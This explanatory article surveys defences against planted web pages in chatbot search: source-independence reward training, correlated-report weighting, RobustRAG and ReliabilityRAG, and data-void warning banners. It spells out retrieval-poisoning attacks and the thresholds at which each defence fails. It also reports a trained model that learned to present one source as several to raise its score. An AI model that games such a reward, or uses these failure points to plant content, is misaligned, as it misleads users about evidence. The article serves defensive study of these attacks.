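An answer that fails the third question scores 3, and one that passes everything scores 7. The researchers trained a small language model to do the grading, and it gave the correct score in 83.9% of test cases, up from 38.3% before training. They then used its scores as the only reward while training another small model, Qwen3-8B, to write answers from a fixed set of search results. A separate, much stronger model graded the answers to 512 questions, and the average score rose from 2.83 to 4.19.

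| Result | Answers before training | Answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| No valid citation, or fewer than two supporting pages | 228 | 24 |
| Several supporting pages from one original source | 123 | 172 |
| At least two independent sources | 161 | 316 |

The number of answers with independent sources nearly doubled, but mostly because the model learned to cite more pages. Among answers that cited at least two supporting pages, the share with independent sources rose only from 57% to 65%. The number of answers that presented one source as several also rose. The experiment's design partly explains these results. The model couldn't search again, and when all the results come from one source, no honest answer can score above 3. A chatbot that could look for a second source might improve more.

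Another limitation is that the score measures how an answer uses its evidence, not whether the answer is true. Two independent sources can both be wrong, and Zhao and colleagues didn't report whether the trained model gave fewer false answers. The method mainly creates extra work for the developer, who needs thousands of graded examples, but it doesn't have to slow down the finished chatbot.

This scoring may work against thinly covered subjects. An answer that relies on one excellent page scores 2, even if no other page exists. A model trained on this score could learn to cite a second, weaker page alongside the only laboratory test of the Osperra, or to avoid relying on the test at all. A developer could prevent this by giving full marks to answers that disclose they have only one source.

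### Counting information instead of reports

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* offers a general principle for weighing reports. The name comes from Sybil attacks, in which one participant creates many false identities. The paper applies the term to a report that adds a voice without adding information, and defines it as follows:

*I*(Θ; *Z* | *R*) = 0

Here Θ is the unknown fact, *R* is the set of reports the system already has, and *Z* is a new report. The expression measures how much *Z* would add to what *R* already reveals about Θ. If that amount is zero, *Z* should not change the system's confidence, however different it looks from the earlier reports.

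Reports that share a source can still add information, but only up to a limit. In the paper's simplest statistical model, *m* reports whose errors have a correlation of *ρ* are worth *m* / (1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1)) independent reports. With a correlation of 0.5, two reports are worth 1.33 independent reports, a hundred are worth 1.98, and no number is worth more than two.

The paper also tests a method that treats reports as independent even when they are all based on one document. In an experiment with more than 20,000 calls to a language model, the method's ranges contained the true value 94% of the time with one report but only 26% of the time with 32. The problem disappeared as more of the reports came from separate documents.

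Applying the principle to the web is much harder, because the system has to identify where each report came from. The paper tested software that groups reports by how similar they look. The software was measuring style, since changing only the similarity altered its estimate of the number of groups by 1.4 on average, while a fourfold change in the number of real sources altered it by 0.04. Reliable records of origin would solve this, but few web pages carry them, and anyone planting pages has a strong motive to forge them. If search systems began to require such records, small publishers without the means to produce them would be the first to suffer.

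### Answering from each page separately

A chatbot can limit the damage from a bad page without identifying it. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called RobustRAG. In its usual setting, the model answers the question ten times, each time from a different page, responding "I don't know" if the page has nothing relevant. Software then counts how many answers contain each keyword and discards the rare keywords. The model writes its final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the pages again. A planted page can raise a keyword's count by only one, however persuasive it is.

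For multiple-choice questions, the method counts each page's answer as one vote. Planted pages can't change the result if the winning answer's lead among the honest pages is larger than the number of planted pages. Suppose six honest pages reject the claim that the Osperra removes lead and two support it. Two planted pages supporting the claim would make the vote 6 to 4, so the result would stay the same.

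This gives the method a guarantee that most defences lack. With one bad page among ten, the researchers could prove that the answer would be right for about 70% of multiple-choice questions and between 26% and 38% of questions with short written answers, whatever the bad page contained. The method did better against the attacks they tried, which succeeded at most 15% of the time, compared with up to 100% without the defence.

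Answers took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long. Accuracy on short questions hardly changed in most cases, but the quality of short biographies fell by up to 15 points out of 100. The method isn't designed for questions that need information from several pages, such as a comparison of two water filters. The tests used models from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures are out of date, but the limits of the guarantee still apply because they come from arithmetic.

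RobustRAG's guarantee assumes that an attacker controls only a few of the retrieved pages, because a trusted search engine chooses them. When five of the ten pages are bad, no guarantee remains. RobustRAG counts pages rather than sources, so five copies of one claim get five votes. It therefore works best against an isolated planted page on a well-covered subject, where the danger was already small.

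RobustRAG also fails in a data void. For short answers, it keeps a keyword by default if the keyword's count reaches 0.2*n* or 3, whichever is lower, where *n* is the number of pages that produced an answer. If nine pages are irrelevant and only the planted one produces an answer, *n* is 1 and the threshold is 0.2, so every keyword from the planted page passes. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that no method of this kind can work unless useful honest pages outnumber malicious ones.

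*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), a later method, adds the search engine's ranking. Like the earlier method, it has the model answer from each page separately. A second program then finds answers that contradict each other, and the model is given only the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, the method chooses the one with the higher-ranked pages.

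The method's main guarantee holds if at most a fifth of the pages are bad and the second program rarely makes mistakes. With eight honest pages, that program must wrongly report a contradiction between any two of them less than about 6% of the time. If it never made mistakes, the method would work as long as fewer than half of the pages were bad. Beyond that point, the method can discard the honest pages. For example, it would reject four honest pages in favour of six planted ones that agree with one another, because the planted pages form a larger set.

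### Warning that reliable sources are few

When there are no good pages, a chatbot can still tell the user so. Google has tried this in ordinary search, with a banner warning that the results "may not have reliable information on this topic". In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) looked for these banners by running 1.4 million searches that people had recommended on social media. They repeated the searches three times over about a year.

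Google's banner for unreliable results appeared on 0.021% of searches in October 2023, on 0.015% in March 2024 and on none in September 2024. The researchers trained their own model to recognise similar results, and it flagged 29 to 58 times as many searches as Google had. On average, 3.2% of the searches that had a banner no longer had it about four hours later. No banners appeared on searches restricted to a single website, even one known for conspiracy theories.

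Better search results don't explain why the banners vanished. The average quality score of the websites in the results barely changed, from 0.782 to 0.792 on a scale of 0 to 1, and many searches that used to show a banner still returned poor sites. Google may have stopped using the banners.

Robertson and colleagues cite experiments in which warnings generally helped people judge poor or biased results. Another study they cite found that warning people about sources with unknown reputations may slightly reduce their trust in accurate sources. This defence could therefore again harm new and local publishers, even though it isn't aimed at them.

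Detectors that warn users about data voids can also raise too many false alarms. As an invented example, suppose 1% of questions fall into a data void, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 questions, it would issue 90 correct warnings and 495 mistaken ones, and users would soon learn to ignore the warnings. Any warning about a rare problem therefore needs a very low rate of false alarms.

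A chatbot can give a more specific warning than a banner can, such as "The only page I found about this filter is by the company that sells it." This gives the user a reason for doubt that is easy to check, and the chatbot doesn't have to decide whether the claim is false. Warnings of any kind were uncommon in the 56-claim experiment. To be useful, they should come before the claim.

Declining to answer is safer still but loses more correct answers. When the chatbots in NewsGuard's audits stopped declining, they gave more correct answers as well as more false ones. A chatbot would do better to decline only when every source its search finds has a stake in the answer. That makes most sense for questions such as a bank's phone number, where a wrong answer can cost the user money and the right one is easy to find elsewhere.

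### Filling the gaps

These defences all rely on what the web already contains. If missing coverage is the main problem, the most direct remedy is to publish something reliable. Suppose again that a search system is 50 times as likely to select a reliable page as a planted one. If a subject has only one planted page, adding one reliable page would cut the planted share of the results from 100% to about 2%. If there are 100 planted copies, the same page would cut the planted share only to 67%, so a subject with many planted copies needs several reliable pages or a filter as well.

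The best evidence that fact-checks help is the study of 63 fabrications. Models did better on the ones fact-checkers had debunked, though ordinary news coverage may explain part of the difference. If the benefit comes mainly through training, as the researchers think, most of it won't arrive until developers train new versions of their models. A fact-check can still affect live retrieval within days.

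Many reputable sites block training crawlers, which keeps their corrections out of future training data. A fact-checker who wants to correct chatbots therefore has a good reason to let these crawlers in, even if a newspaper that sells subscriptions doesn't.

Fact-checkers would have to choose among thousands of obscure stories that may never reach anyone, and debunking a story nobody has heard of can spread it. They could start with questions that people already ask, which AI companies can see in their records. Many gaps call for something other than a fact-check, such as a laboratory test for a question about the Osperra, or a reporter who attended the meeting for a question about a council decision.

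Paid access to news addresses blocked crawlers, though nobody has yet isolated its effect on chatbots' answers. It can restore access to existing articles, but it adds coverage only if publishers spend the money on reporting. On a thinly covered subject such as water filters, AI companies might gain more by paying a small magazine to run tests than by signing another deal with a large newspaper, provided they let the magazine publish the results openly. Competing chatbots could then use the results too.
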